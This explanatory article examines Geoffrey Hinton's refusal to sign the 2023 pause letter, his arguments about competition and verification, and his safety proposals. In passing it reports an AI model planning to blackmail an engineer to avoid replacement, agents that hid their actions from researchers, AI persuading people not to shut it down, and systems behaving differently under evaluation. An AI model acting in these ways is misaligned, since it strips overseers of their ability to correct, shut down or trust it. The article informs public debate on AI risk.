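# Geoffrey Hinton on why AI development cannot be paused, and the 2023 Future of Life Institute letter

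## The March 2023 pause letter and Hinton's decision not to sign

A pause in AI development is a halt, for a set time or until some condition is met, in training more powerful AI systems. The best-known call for one is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks did much to make such systems possible, did not sign. About five weeks later he left Google and began to warn in public that AI might take control away from people. So he shared the main fear behind the letter, but he thought nobody could bring about a pause.

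Hinton comes from England and spent most of his career in Canada and the United States, much of it at the University of Toronto. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns by changing the strengths of the connections. In 1986 Hinton co-authored a paper on back-propagation, a method for calculating how much each connection contributed to an error so that training can correct it. Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023) describes the paper as a milestone. In 2012 he and two graduate students built a network that could identify objects in pictures, and Google later paid $44 million for the company he had started based on that work, according to Fortune (2024). One of those students, Ilya Sutskever, later became chief scientist at OpenAI. Hinton worked at Google for ten years, until spring 2023. He shared the 2018 Turing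 Award, the main prize in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

### Why Hinton became alarmed in early 2023

For about fifty years, Hinton assumed that machines would get better by becoming more like brains. He also thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more. He gave up both beliefs within a few months.

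In Digital Watch's transcript *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Hinton traced the change to a project on how analog hardware could run a large language model on 30 watts instead of megawatts. The work convinced him that digital computers have an advantage no brain can have. Engineers can run many copies of one digital model, all with identical connection strengths. Each copy processes a different part of the data and computes how the connections should change. The system then combines those changes and applies them to every copy, so each one gains what all of them learned. People can't do this, because no two brains have the same wiring. A person has to put knowledge into sentences, and the listener has to work out what to change in their own head. On PBS's *Amanpour and Company* (2023), Hinton estimated that people share knowledge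 at hundreds of bits a second and digital models at trillions.

He gave two further reasons on the same programme. The first was that PaLM, a Google chatbot, could explain why jokes were funny, which he had long used as a private test of understanding. The second was that chatbots had thousands of times more common-sense knowledge than any person, despite having only about a trillion connections compared with the human brain's 100 trillion or so. Hinton concluded that their learning algorithm was probably better than the brain's. This inference is weaker than the point about copying, because a chatbot also trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and that alone might account for much of the difference in knowledge. GPT-4 added to his worry. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he told a conference on 3 May 2023 that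 models like it were starting to do common-sense reasoning.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of human control over the future. Hinton's narrower version is that AI systems become more intelligent than people and take over. He tied this to alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or what is good for them. As Brown relates his argument, a system able to set its own subgoals will find that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", because control helps with almost any other goal. This can go wrong even if the system has no malice. If the system is much smarter than its overseers, it will also be better at manipulating them.

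### The text of the letter

The pause letter raised a similar fear alongside several others. It described laboratories as being in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their makers could understand or reliably control. It asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate away even fulfilling jobs, or replace humanity, and whether anyone should "risk loss of control of our civilization".

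Their request had several parts:

- **What was to stop.** Only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- **For how long.** At least six months, starting immediately.
- **Who had to take part.** All AI laboratories, or in a later sentence "all key actors".
- **On what terms.** The pause had to be public and verifiable, meaning that others could check that a laboratory was keeping to it.
- **What if the laboratories did not agree quickly.** Governments should step in and impose a moratorium.

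During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers were also to work with policymakers on regulation, including new authorities for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

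The signatories wanted work on existing AI systems to continue, with more emphasis on making them accurate, interpretable and safe, and they said explicitly that they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general. Two days after the first press reports, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that products already on the market could stay in use and that the request concerned "a very small pool of actors".

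The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", so in the same FAQ the Institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy and pausing runs above some threshold. It also conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The six months were meant to get companies to stop racing and start coordinating. The signatories required that the pause be verifiable, and they listed tracking computing power among the things regulators should eventually do, but they did not describe how anyone would check on a laboratory during the pause.

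### Who signed

Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with outside experts, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Both signed it, as did Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Emad Mostaque of the image-generation company Stability AI, and Hopfield, who would share the Nobel Prize with Hinton the following year. Most of the prominent signatories were American, British or European, but Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also signed.

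The Future of Life Institute dates the letter 22 March 2023, and the press picked it up a week later, after someone had shared the embargoed text on social media. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported it on 29 March. The Institute displayed 27,565 signatures by 5 May and 31,810 by August 2026. However, *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil, 2023), dated 31 March, already gave the count as "over 30,000", more than the Institute displayed five weeks later. The newsletter's figure may include unverified names, since the Institute had many waiting to be checked in the first days.

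Some of the early names were false, and the Institute said that people had added them maliciously. LeCun's name was briefly on the list, and some press reports wrongly counted him as a signatory. IoT World Today's *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of ‘Powerful’ AI* quotes his response on Twitter, which he later deleted: "Nope. I did not sign this letter. I disagree with its premise." VentureBeat reported that in April he argued against the pause in an online discussion with the AI researcher Andrew Ng. Of the three Turing laureates, only Bengio signed. Hinton did not sign either, though unlike LeCun he largely accepted the letter's premise.

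### The first explanation: his job at Google

Hinton's resignation became public on 1 May 2023 in an interview with the New York Times, which also gave the first explanation for why he had not signed the letter. According to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*, the Times reported that he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had resigned.

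This fits what he said on PBS, that he did not think it honest to take a company's money and then ignore its interests when talking to the media. It also fits his conduct in 2018, when he objected to Google's work with the US military but did not sign the protest letter that more than 4,000 colleagues signed, according to The Irish Times' *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* (2023). In an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023), Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, criticised him for not speaking out while he worked there.

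Still, working for Google or its parent company, Alphabet, did not rule out signing. The letter's prominent signatories include three researchers at DeepMind, which Alphabet also owned. Hinton was a vice president at Google, so his signature would have looked more like a judgement on the company than theirs. He avoided criticizing particular companies, but he did discuss the danger while still at Google. In March, he told CBS it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*.

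He also did not sign a second open letter that spring, by leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. We can infer very little from that, because the letter did not call for a pause and all nineteen signatories were past, current or incoming presidents of the society. One of them, Bart Selman, also signed the pause letter.

On the day the coverage appeared, Hinton wrote on Twitter that the Times had wrongly implied he left Google to criticise it. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had "acted very responsibly"; MobileSyrup reproduces the post. On PBS a week later, he called the story that he left because Google was doing bad things "more or less the opposite of the truth". He has since added that he was 75 and had decided to retire anyway.

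### The second explanation: he thought the request was wrong

Some outlets went beyond the Times explanation. SlashGear's *Neural Network Pioneer Geoffrey Hinton Sounds The Alarm On AI* says Hinton "would have also signed the letter" had he not been working for Google, and ITPro's *Who is Yann LeCun?* implies that he did sign.

The inference is understandable, because in the same Times interview Hinton said that companies should not scale AI up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". Fortune (2023) reported this remark alongside the news that he had not signed. The signatories had taken a very similar position, that powerful systems should be developed only once people are confident the risks are manageable.

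But Hinton rejected the inference almost at once. On 2 May he told CNN that he had not signed because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't", as Korn reported in *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*. The next day, in Brown's account, he said that stopping might be rational but expecting it was naive. On 5 May he told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic". When PBS asked him on 9 May why he had not signed, he granted that the letter may have been useful for drawing press coverage but called its request "completely unrealistic".

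The two explanations are compatible. His job gave him a reason to keep quiet in March and April, but that doesn't show what he would have done without the job. His behaviour in May is better evidence. He no longer worked for Google and was giving interviews almost daily, and the letter was still collecting signatures. If Google had been the only obstacle, he could have signed that week. Instead he argued against the request in at least four places. This doesn't show which reason weighed more with him in March, but the only support for the claim that he would otherwise have signed is the Times explanation, which he contradicted within a day. The remark about scaling up is also consistent with this, since he thought companies ought to hold back but did not believe that they would.

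His objection does not always match what the letter proposed, though. He described it to CNN as a petition "saying we should stop working on AI", and argued on PBS that AI would be too useful to stop, for reading medical scans, designing materials for solar cells and predicting floods. The signatories had proposed a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, which would have left most such work alone, so this argument applies to a much broader ban. His point about China is harder to dismiss, because the signatories had made the participation of "all key actors" a condition of the pause. The Institute replied in its FAQ that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

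## Why Hinton thinks competition rules out a halt

Since May 2023, Hinton has predicted that nobody will halt AI development, because companies compete with each other and so do countries. In June 2025, the podcast host Steven Bartlett asked him whether anything could slow AI down, and he gave much the same answer he had given CNN two years earlier. "If the US slowed it down, China wouldn't slow it down," he said, according to the transcript of *The Diary of a CEO* published by The Singju Post (2025).

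### Whether AI development should stop and whether it will

At EmTech Digital, an MIT Technology Review conference, on 3 May 2023, the interviewer asked Hinton why people should not just stop developing AI. According to the transcript in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, he replied that stopping might be quite sensible for anyone who took the existential risk seriously, as he now did. But he saw no way to make it happen, so he thought it "silly to sign petitions saying please stop now".

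Hinton has been much less consistent about whether AI development should stop than about whether it will. Two days after EmTech, in a PBS NewsHour interview published by Bennett and Cuevas, he said it would be "a big mistake to stop developing this stuff", because AI would do so much good in medicine and elsewhere. Fortune (2023) reported that he wrote on Twitter the same day that development should continue. In late 2023 he told The New Yorker's radio programme that it was "not unreasonable to say we'd be better off without this", and compared AI to fossil fuels. Each time, he still predicted that development would not stop. That forecast doesn't depend on whether a pause would be good, so arguments for the benefits of a pause don't refute it, and it gives no reason to think a pause would be bad.

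In the same radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he said that if the United Nations really worked, "possibly something like that could stop it", though he added that AI might be too useful to stop even then. So the main obstacle, in his view, is that nobody has authority over all the competitors.

### Companies

Hinton's best evidence about companies is that Google once held back. At EmTech he said the world had a "holiday" from about 2017, because Google had developed the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, but did not release what it built with it. He said Google was protecting its reputation and knew that release could have bad consequences. This could last only while Google was the sole leader. Once OpenAI had built similar systems with Microsoft's money, and Microsoft had decided to release them, Google "didn't have really much choice".

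This is Hinton's own account of his former employer's motives, and it describes restraint in releasing models. Google kept training them during those years, and one result was PaLM, the chatbot whose explanations of jokes impressed him. Google's restraint therefore shows that a company with no close rival can keep a product off the market, but Google didn't stop making its systems more powerful.

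Hinton also said in May 2023 that Google was behaving as responsibly as anyone could expect under capitalism, but that it was "legally obliged to maximize utility for its shareholders" (Fortune, 2023). He repeated the legal claim on *The Diary of a CEO*. This overstates the law, since American courts give directors wide freedom to decide what serves a company in the long run, and Hinton mentions no legal trouble resulting from Google's years of caution. But the commercial pressure is real. On 31 March 2023, nine days after the date on the pause letter, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*).

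In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which controlled the company on behalf of a nonprofit, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. In February 2024, at an event held by the Vector Institute, a Toronto research organisation that Hinton advises, he described this as a situation "slanted entirely in favor of safety, and profits still won". He concluded that slowing AI down was "not feasible" because there was "too much economic gain from going fast", according to IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton*.

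The example is weaker than he made it sound. The board said that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, and announced no plan to slow down. Hinton also had no private knowledge of the matter. His former student Sutskever sat on that board, but Hinton said in 2025 that Sutskever does not talk to him about what happened at OpenAI. The episode does show that a board with the formal power to remove a chief executive could not keep him out once staff and a major investor opposed the removal. A board that tried to halt training would probably face similar opposition.

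### Governments and weapons

Hinton argues that governments won't make all the companies stop at once, though in principle they could, because governments are competitors too and want AI for their armed forces. At EmTech he said that governments would refuse to stop "for that reason alone". On *The Diary of a CEO* he pointed to the European Union's AI rules, which exempt military uses, and said that governments were willing to regulate companies and people but not themselves.

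The military argument is a good reason to doubt that any government will give up military AI, but a weaker reason to doubt that governments would limit the largest training runs, because many of the weapons Hinton has in mind don't need them. He told Bartlett that countries can make lethal autonomous weapons now, with machines less intelligent than people, and described a drone costing less than £200 that had followed him through a wood in Sussex. A state could build thousands of such drones without training anything more powerful than GPT-4. The argument applies to a cap on frontier models only to the extent that armed forces want those models too, for example for cyberattacks or intelligence analysis.

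Hinton also doesn't treat competition with China as a decisive argument against regulation. He told Bartlett about an advertisement running in the United States that opposed AI regulation because it would hurt the country in that competition. Hinton agreed that it would, but said a country has to decide whether it wants to compete "by doing things that will do a lot of harm to your society". So he thinks a government can sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage. His forecast about a halt must therefore depend on the disadvantage being too large or the rival being impossible to trust.

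### A worked example

A simple game with invented numbers shows when this is so. Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to race to build more powerful AI or hold back. If only one races, it gains an advantage worth 6 and the other loses 6. If both race, the advantages cancel out. Racing also creates some chance of an AI takeover, which hurts both countries equally wherever it starts. Suppose first that both countries put the expected loss from takeover at 2 each if one races and 4 each if both do. Each cell lists A's result first.

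| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −8, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, −8 | −4, −4 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A gets −4 by racing and −8 by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get −4 each, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is close to what Hinton describes. Each country can sincerely believe that a halt would be best for everyone and still refuse to stop.

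Now suppose everything else stays the same, but both countries think takeover is a much greater danger, with an expected loss of 8 if one races and 12 if both do.

| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −14, −2 |
| **A races** | −2, −14 | −12, −12 |

If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, because it gets 0 instead of −2. Mutual restraint is stable, since neither country gains by breaking it. But mutual racing is also stable, because if B races, A gets −12 by racing and −14 by holding back. A's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks it is that B is secretly racing. With these numbers, A should hold back if it puts that chance below one half and race if it puts it higher.

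Verification matters in both games. In the second, it gives each country the confidence to hold back. In the first, knowing that B is holding back only makes racing more attractive to A, so verification helps only if B can find out quickly and respond. If B would discover A's training run within weeks and start its own, A can't expect to keep the 4 for long. A's choice is then between 0 and something close to −4, so restraint looks better.

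The expected losses in these tables are what governments believe they would lose. A government that thinks takeover is far-fetched will act as in the first game, even if the actual danger matches the second. Public warnings about takeover, including Hinton's own, could change that belief, so they are one of the few things that could make his forecast wrong.

### Cooperation against takeover

Hinton makes an exception that resembles the second game. He told CNN that AI takeover was like nuclear war, in which "we all lose", so the United States and China should be able to reach an agreement, according to BigDATAwire's *AI Threat 'Like Nuclear Weapons,' Hinton Says* (2023). At EmTech he called this his "one hope". He was more confident a week later in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the "Existential Threat" of AI* (2023), where he said "we will get collaboration between all the companies and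 all the countries", since none of them wants a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at essentially all mental tasks) to take over. He expected much less cooperation on fake videos, because some politicians would benefit from them.

This hope is in tension with his forecast, because the systems that might take over are the same ones that companies and countries are racing to build. If the shared danger is enough to bring the United States and China to an agreement, it isn't obvious why that agreement couldn't limit training. One answer is that the two governments could share methods for keeping AI under control while competing on everything else. The nuclear comparison fits that answer quite well. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to avoid a war while keeping large arsenals, which they continued to enlarge for much of the Cold War. But they also agreed to limit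 some weapons, and they could check many of those limits by counting missile silos and submarines from satellites.

Hinton doubts that anyone could do the same for AI. "It's very hard to verify whether people are doing it," he told CNN. The difficulty depends on the limit. No inspector could confirm that a country had stopped all work on AI, since a researcher can do some of it on a laptop. The Future of Life Institute suggested capping the computation in a single training run, which is easier to check. A frontier run needs thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could track chip sales, look for large data centres by their power use and cooling equipment, and examine records of what the chips had been doing.

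Verification would still face serious difficulties. The same chips train new models and run existing ones for customers, so inspectors who find a full data centre can't be sure what it is for. Companies and armies would not want foreign inspectors to see their code or data, so inspectors would have to be able to tell that a training run was too large without learning much else. Better training methods also get more capability out of the same computation, so a cap that is strict one year may allow dangerous systems a few years later. A country might also hide a smaller site, though the number of chips it would need puts some limit on this. Verification is therefore likely to be imperfect, but in the second game that is enough, provided it keeps each side's suspicion of the other low.

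### What the letter's supporters and other critics expected

In the CNN version of his objection, Hinton assumes that only Americans would stop. The signatories had asked all laboratories to stop together for only six months. Such a short pause reduces both what a rival could gain by continuing and how much danger the pause could avert, so its length alone doesn't settle which game the laboratories were in.

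Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter as president of the Future of Life Institute, largely agreed with Hinton about what companies would do. Six months after the letter, he told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop them. He said many executives had privately wanted a pause, but "they were trapped in this race to the bottom", and no company could pause alone. The Institute had similarly argued in its FAQ that a public commitment by all the laboratories would relieve the pressure on each. If this is right, the executives' problem looks more like the second game than the first, and a credible joint promise could solve it. But an executive gives up nothing by privately telling a campaigner that he or she wants a pause, and Tegmark did not name the executives who had done so.

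Tegmark disagreed with Hinton about whether the request was worth making. He considered the letter a success because it made fear of AI respectable, and he pointed to US Senate hearings and the British government's planned summit on AI safety. He also thought a pause could come about indirectly, because if governments agreed on safety standards, companies would have to hold back any model that did not yet meet them.

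Many signatories had been just as doubtful about a pause. For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early signatories connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none of the respondents had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. They wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed expected a pause, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious.

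About a quarter of the people contacted took part, and those willing to discuss their doubts may have been more likely to reply, so we can't infer from the study what most of the signatories believed. The study does show that some people signed without the naivety Hinton saw in the request. One participant, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, thought a pause was unlikely partly because companies did not trust each other to stop, which is nearly the same diagnosis as Hinton's.

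Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, refused to sign the letter for reasons that overlap with Hinton's. He said that only the signatories would have stopped, that a useful pause would have to include China, and that nobody could monitor it. He also argued that a pause could make matters worse, an objection Hinton did not raise in these interviews. Chips and data centres would keep improving during a moratorium, so many more groups could afford to train powerful systems when it ended, and the race would be harder to manage than one between a few leaders who know each other. However, Hassabis's example was a ten-year moratorium, and six months of hardware progress would have had a far smaller effect. His preference for a race with few participants also gives some support to the letter, since a small group whose leaders know each other is the easiest to bring to an agreement.

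The Institute offered a precedent for such an agreement. In the 1970s biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and a 1975 conference at Asilomar set rules for resuming them. These researchers stopped work they were eager to do, but most of them worked at universities and had no products on the market, so the precedent doesn't show that companies like Google and OpenAI would do the same.

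### What has happened since 2023

No leading laboratory paused in response to the letter. Hinton predicted this, but the outcome doesn't show that his explanation is right, because laboratories whose leaders thought the danger was small would also have continued.

On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models, a step that Hinton's account makes somewhat surprising. It ordered the company to deny access to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Ten days before the suspension, Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quoted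 a presidential order saying that its section on advanced models did not authorise mandatory licensing. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government's framework for such models is voluntary "in name only".

Washington took the best products of Anthropic, a leading American company, off the market for nearly three weeks despite competition. Hinton's remark that nobody can stop Google competing with Microsoft is therefore true only while governments choose not to intervene. But the outcome was less encouraging for supporters of a pause. The controls ended after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards, and *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. This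 applies Hinton's argument about rivals to access instead of training.

The order was also far from a halt. It restricted who could use two finished models, but it did not stop Anthropic from training their successors, and it did not apply to other companies' models. A laboratory that has withdrawn a model from sale can still use its chips to build a stronger one, just as Google kept training models during the years when it released little. The order may have slowed Anthropic somewhat as a side effect, since it covered the company's own foreign employees and cut off income from the two models. The pause letter had called for the opposite, with existing products staying available and the training of more powerful ones stopping.

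## Safety research as his alternative to a pause

At the Vector Institute event in February 2024, Hinton gave a second reason for not signing the pause letter, one that would apply even if a halt were feasible. IT World Canada reported that he agreed AI was moving too fast, but said "I don't think we're going to solve it by slowing down". He was more concerned with whether people could work out how to make AI benevolent, so that it would not take over, and said speed was "not the main point".

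Developers who don't know how to build a superintelligence that wants people to survive will be no better off after a pause unless somebody uses the time to find out. Hinton therefore puts this research first, and thinks it can go on while development continues.

### Takeover and misuse

Hinton distinguishes the risk that AI itself becomes a bad actor from the risk that bad people use it. In an interview that Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, he said people already misuse AI for fake videos and cyberattacks and may soon use it to design viruses.

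Hinton thinks each kind of misuse needs its own fix. For fake videos, he suggests that media organisations sign their authentic material, as early printers put their names on their books. But a signature only lets viewers check where a video came from, and would not prevent cyberattacks or an AI takeover.

Reducing one risk can make another worse. An AI that always obeyed its user would never seize power on its own initiative, but it would also help a user design a virus. In 2024 Hinton called misuse the more urgent problem, though the research he asks for is mostly about AI takeover.

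### Why he distrusts off switches

In *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), an episode of the podcast One Decision, Hinton gave two reasons why trying to turn off a dangerous AI system would fail if it were smarter than people. It could persuade whoever controlled the off switch not to press it. It might also interfere with the shutdown mechanism, since by then it would probably be allocating work to data centres.

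He took the same view in September 2026, when senators were arguing over a bill to give the government shutdown powers. The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) reports that he told CNN a kill switch would not work in the long run. ZN.UA's Ukrainian account of the interview, *Аварійний вимикач не спрацює, треба, щоб ШІ «любив нас більше за себе»*, gives persuasion as his reason. This leaves open the possibility that a switch could be useful against weaker systems.

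A system can resist a shutdown without fearing death, because it can't achieve its goal if it stops running. Hinton often cites a test in which a model learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and then planned to blackmail him. Anthropic invented the scenario to test its own model, so the result shows that a model can form such a plan, but not how often one would outside a test.

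The July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face is better evidence, because the target was real. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part. According to *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), Hinton pointed out that people had told the agents to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and that the agents had then cooperated and hidden their actions from researchers.

Written rules have a different weakness. Hinton imagines an AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent one might conclude that getting rid of people is the best method. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world. But understanding what people meant doesn't make a system care about it, and Hinton said that AI systems' main concern at present is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". Programmers can't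 type in a different concern, because a neural network learns from data. He compares programmers' influence over the network to a parent's influence over a child, and complains that developers train chatbots on everything they can find, including the diaries of serial killers.

### A mother's care for her child

Since August 2025 Hinton has proposed building superintelligence to care about people as a mother cares about her baby. He says a baby controlling its mother is the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, a TMTPost interview from later that year, he explained that this works because a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, hormones reward her for looking after it, and she wants the best for it whatever its abilities.

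Hinton's proposal would have people give up a good deal of control, much as a baby can get its mother to feed it but doesn't decide where the family lives. He expects technology executives to resist the idea because they assume people must stay in charge. He also told The Atlantic in September 2026 that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when its task required it, but that a system so much smarter than people would often take control anyway. His proposal could therefore work as intended and still lead to a permanent loss of human control, which many people want to prevent.

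Nobody knows how to build such a system. Hinton said on One Decision that training AI on good behaviour would go a long way, but that making it reliably benevolent needed urgent research. Checking the result would also be hard. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) warns that advanced systems might behave differently when they are being evaluated. A system that training had rewarded for imitating care could pass the same tests as one that really cared.

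Hinton's views on competition between AI systems raise another difficulty. In BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024), he argued that a slightly more self-interested chatbot would grab more data centres, become smarter and beat its rivals. An AI that left resources to people would be at a disadvantage. In 2025 he answered that other "AI mothers" would have to restrain a rogue one. For that to work, the caring systems would need to be more powerful than the rogue one, and he hopes the people with the most resources will build them.

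He has also become less confident that the care would last. In 2025 he argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code would keep its maternal instincts, just as most mothers would not switch theirs off even to make life easier, because the child would suffer. But at the Starmus festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he questioned whether developers could create a protective disposition that would survive such rewriting. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* reported these doubts, relaying a report by the news agency EFE.

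The two positions are compatible because the 2025 argument is only about deliberate changes. A caring system could still damage its own care by accident while trying to improve something else. If each new version has a 99% chance of preserving the previous version's care, the chance that the care survives 100 new versions is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In November 2026 Hinton told PBS's *Firing Line* that AI systems had already begun to make themselves smarter, according to the Chinese translation in 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026).

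### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its learned parameters, so anyone can run or retrain it. In February 2024 Hinton said that the most important regulation would be to stop companies releasing big models this way, which he compared to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American electronics chain. Training a large model is very expensive, but adapting a finished one (fine-tuning) is cheap, so publication spares criminals most of the cost. It also threatens his plan for preventing takeover, because someone could use fine-tuning to remove whatever care the developer had managed to instil.

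Supporters of publishing model weights argue that it lets outside researchers study a model without the company's permission and keeps power from concentrating in a few firms. Hinton has some sympathy with the second argument. On One Decision, he called Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg oligarchs and clearly did not trust them to control AI, yet people like them would control more of it without open-weight models.

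A ban on publishing models would also face the competition problem Hinton raises against a pause, because a company in another country could publish its model anyway, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Publication would at least be easier to police than secret training, because it happens in the open.

### How much effort he asks for

Hinton first said roughly how large the safety effort should be in a tweet of 5 May 2023, which called for people to "also put comparable resources into making sure it's safe" (Daniel, 2023, *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*). Read literally, this means spending about as much money on safety as on capabilities, or half of the total.

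*Managing extreme AI risks* appeared as a preprint that October and in the journal Science in May 2024. In it, Bengio and colleagues ask major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They call this comparable to the funding for capabilities, although a company that spent exactly a third on safety could still spend twice as much on capabilities. The third would also cover reducing bias, making systems reliable in unfamiliar situations and defending against misuse, so research on takeover would get only part of it.

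Hinton later gave his figures as shares of computing power. In June 2024 he told BNN Bloomberg that companies should use 20 to 30% of their computing resources to study how AI might escape human control. In April 2025 he raised this to "like a third", according to CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*.

These figures differ from a share of the budget, which also pays for staff. It is also unclear whether they refer to all of a company's computing power or only the part used for research, since companies use many of their chips to serve customers. If a company uses 60% of its computing power for customers and 40% for research, a third of the total would be more than 80% of its research computing, whereas a third of the research computing would be only about 13% of the total. Hinton's remarks fit either reading, but the second is a much more plausible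 demand.

Companies disclose so little that it is hard to say how far they are from the target. CBS News asked the laboratories it had discussed with Hinton how much of their computing power went to safety research, and none gave a number. Hinton believes the share is far below a third. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that only 1 to 3% of AI publications are about safety, which is consistent with his view. But a count of papers is a poor measure of spending, especially when companies keep much of their research private.

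In July 2023, OpenAI publicly pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligence. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after both had resigned, and Leike complained that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

### Government powers in the 2023 paper

Besides research, Bengio and colleagues want governments to monitor the use of supercomputers, protect whistleblowers and give outside auditors deep access to models from the start of development. Developers would have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. Requirements would tighten automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed.

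Hinton and his co-authors say governments must be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to "halt their development and deployment in response to worrying capabilities" until adequate protections exist. Hinton had called a pause "utterly unrealistic" five months earlier, but the paper calls for governments to prepare for one. His co-authors included Bengio, Russell and Harari, who had all signed the pause letter.

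The proposals differ because the halt in the paper depends on what a system can do and would not start immediately. But to halt training over a worrying capability, a government must be able to detect the training and enforce the order, so Hinton's doubts about verification apply here too. The paper is also a compromise among 25 authors and may not be exactly what he would have proposed alone.

### Competition and safety budgets

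If competition prevents companies from slowing down, it may also prevent them from spending a third of their resources on safety. Hinton's account of OpenAI supports this objection. He told CNN at the end of 2025 that the company had started out very concerned with the risks but had gradually put more emphasis on profit, according to the transcript in Sozai's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns AI has ‘progres…*.

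Hinton proposes regulation, and he told BNN Bloomberg that companies might not object to a safety quota "if all of them had to do it", because it would be equally difficult for each. He doesn't expect governments to act unprompted, and *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him calling for the public to pressure them.

This is a good answer, but it also supports a pause. A halt that bound every company would also be equally hard on each of them, and the pause letter called for one. Hinton needs a reason why governments could impose the quota but not the halt. The best one is probably that a quota lets companies keep improving and selling their products, so it costs them less and gives foreign rivals less of an advantage.

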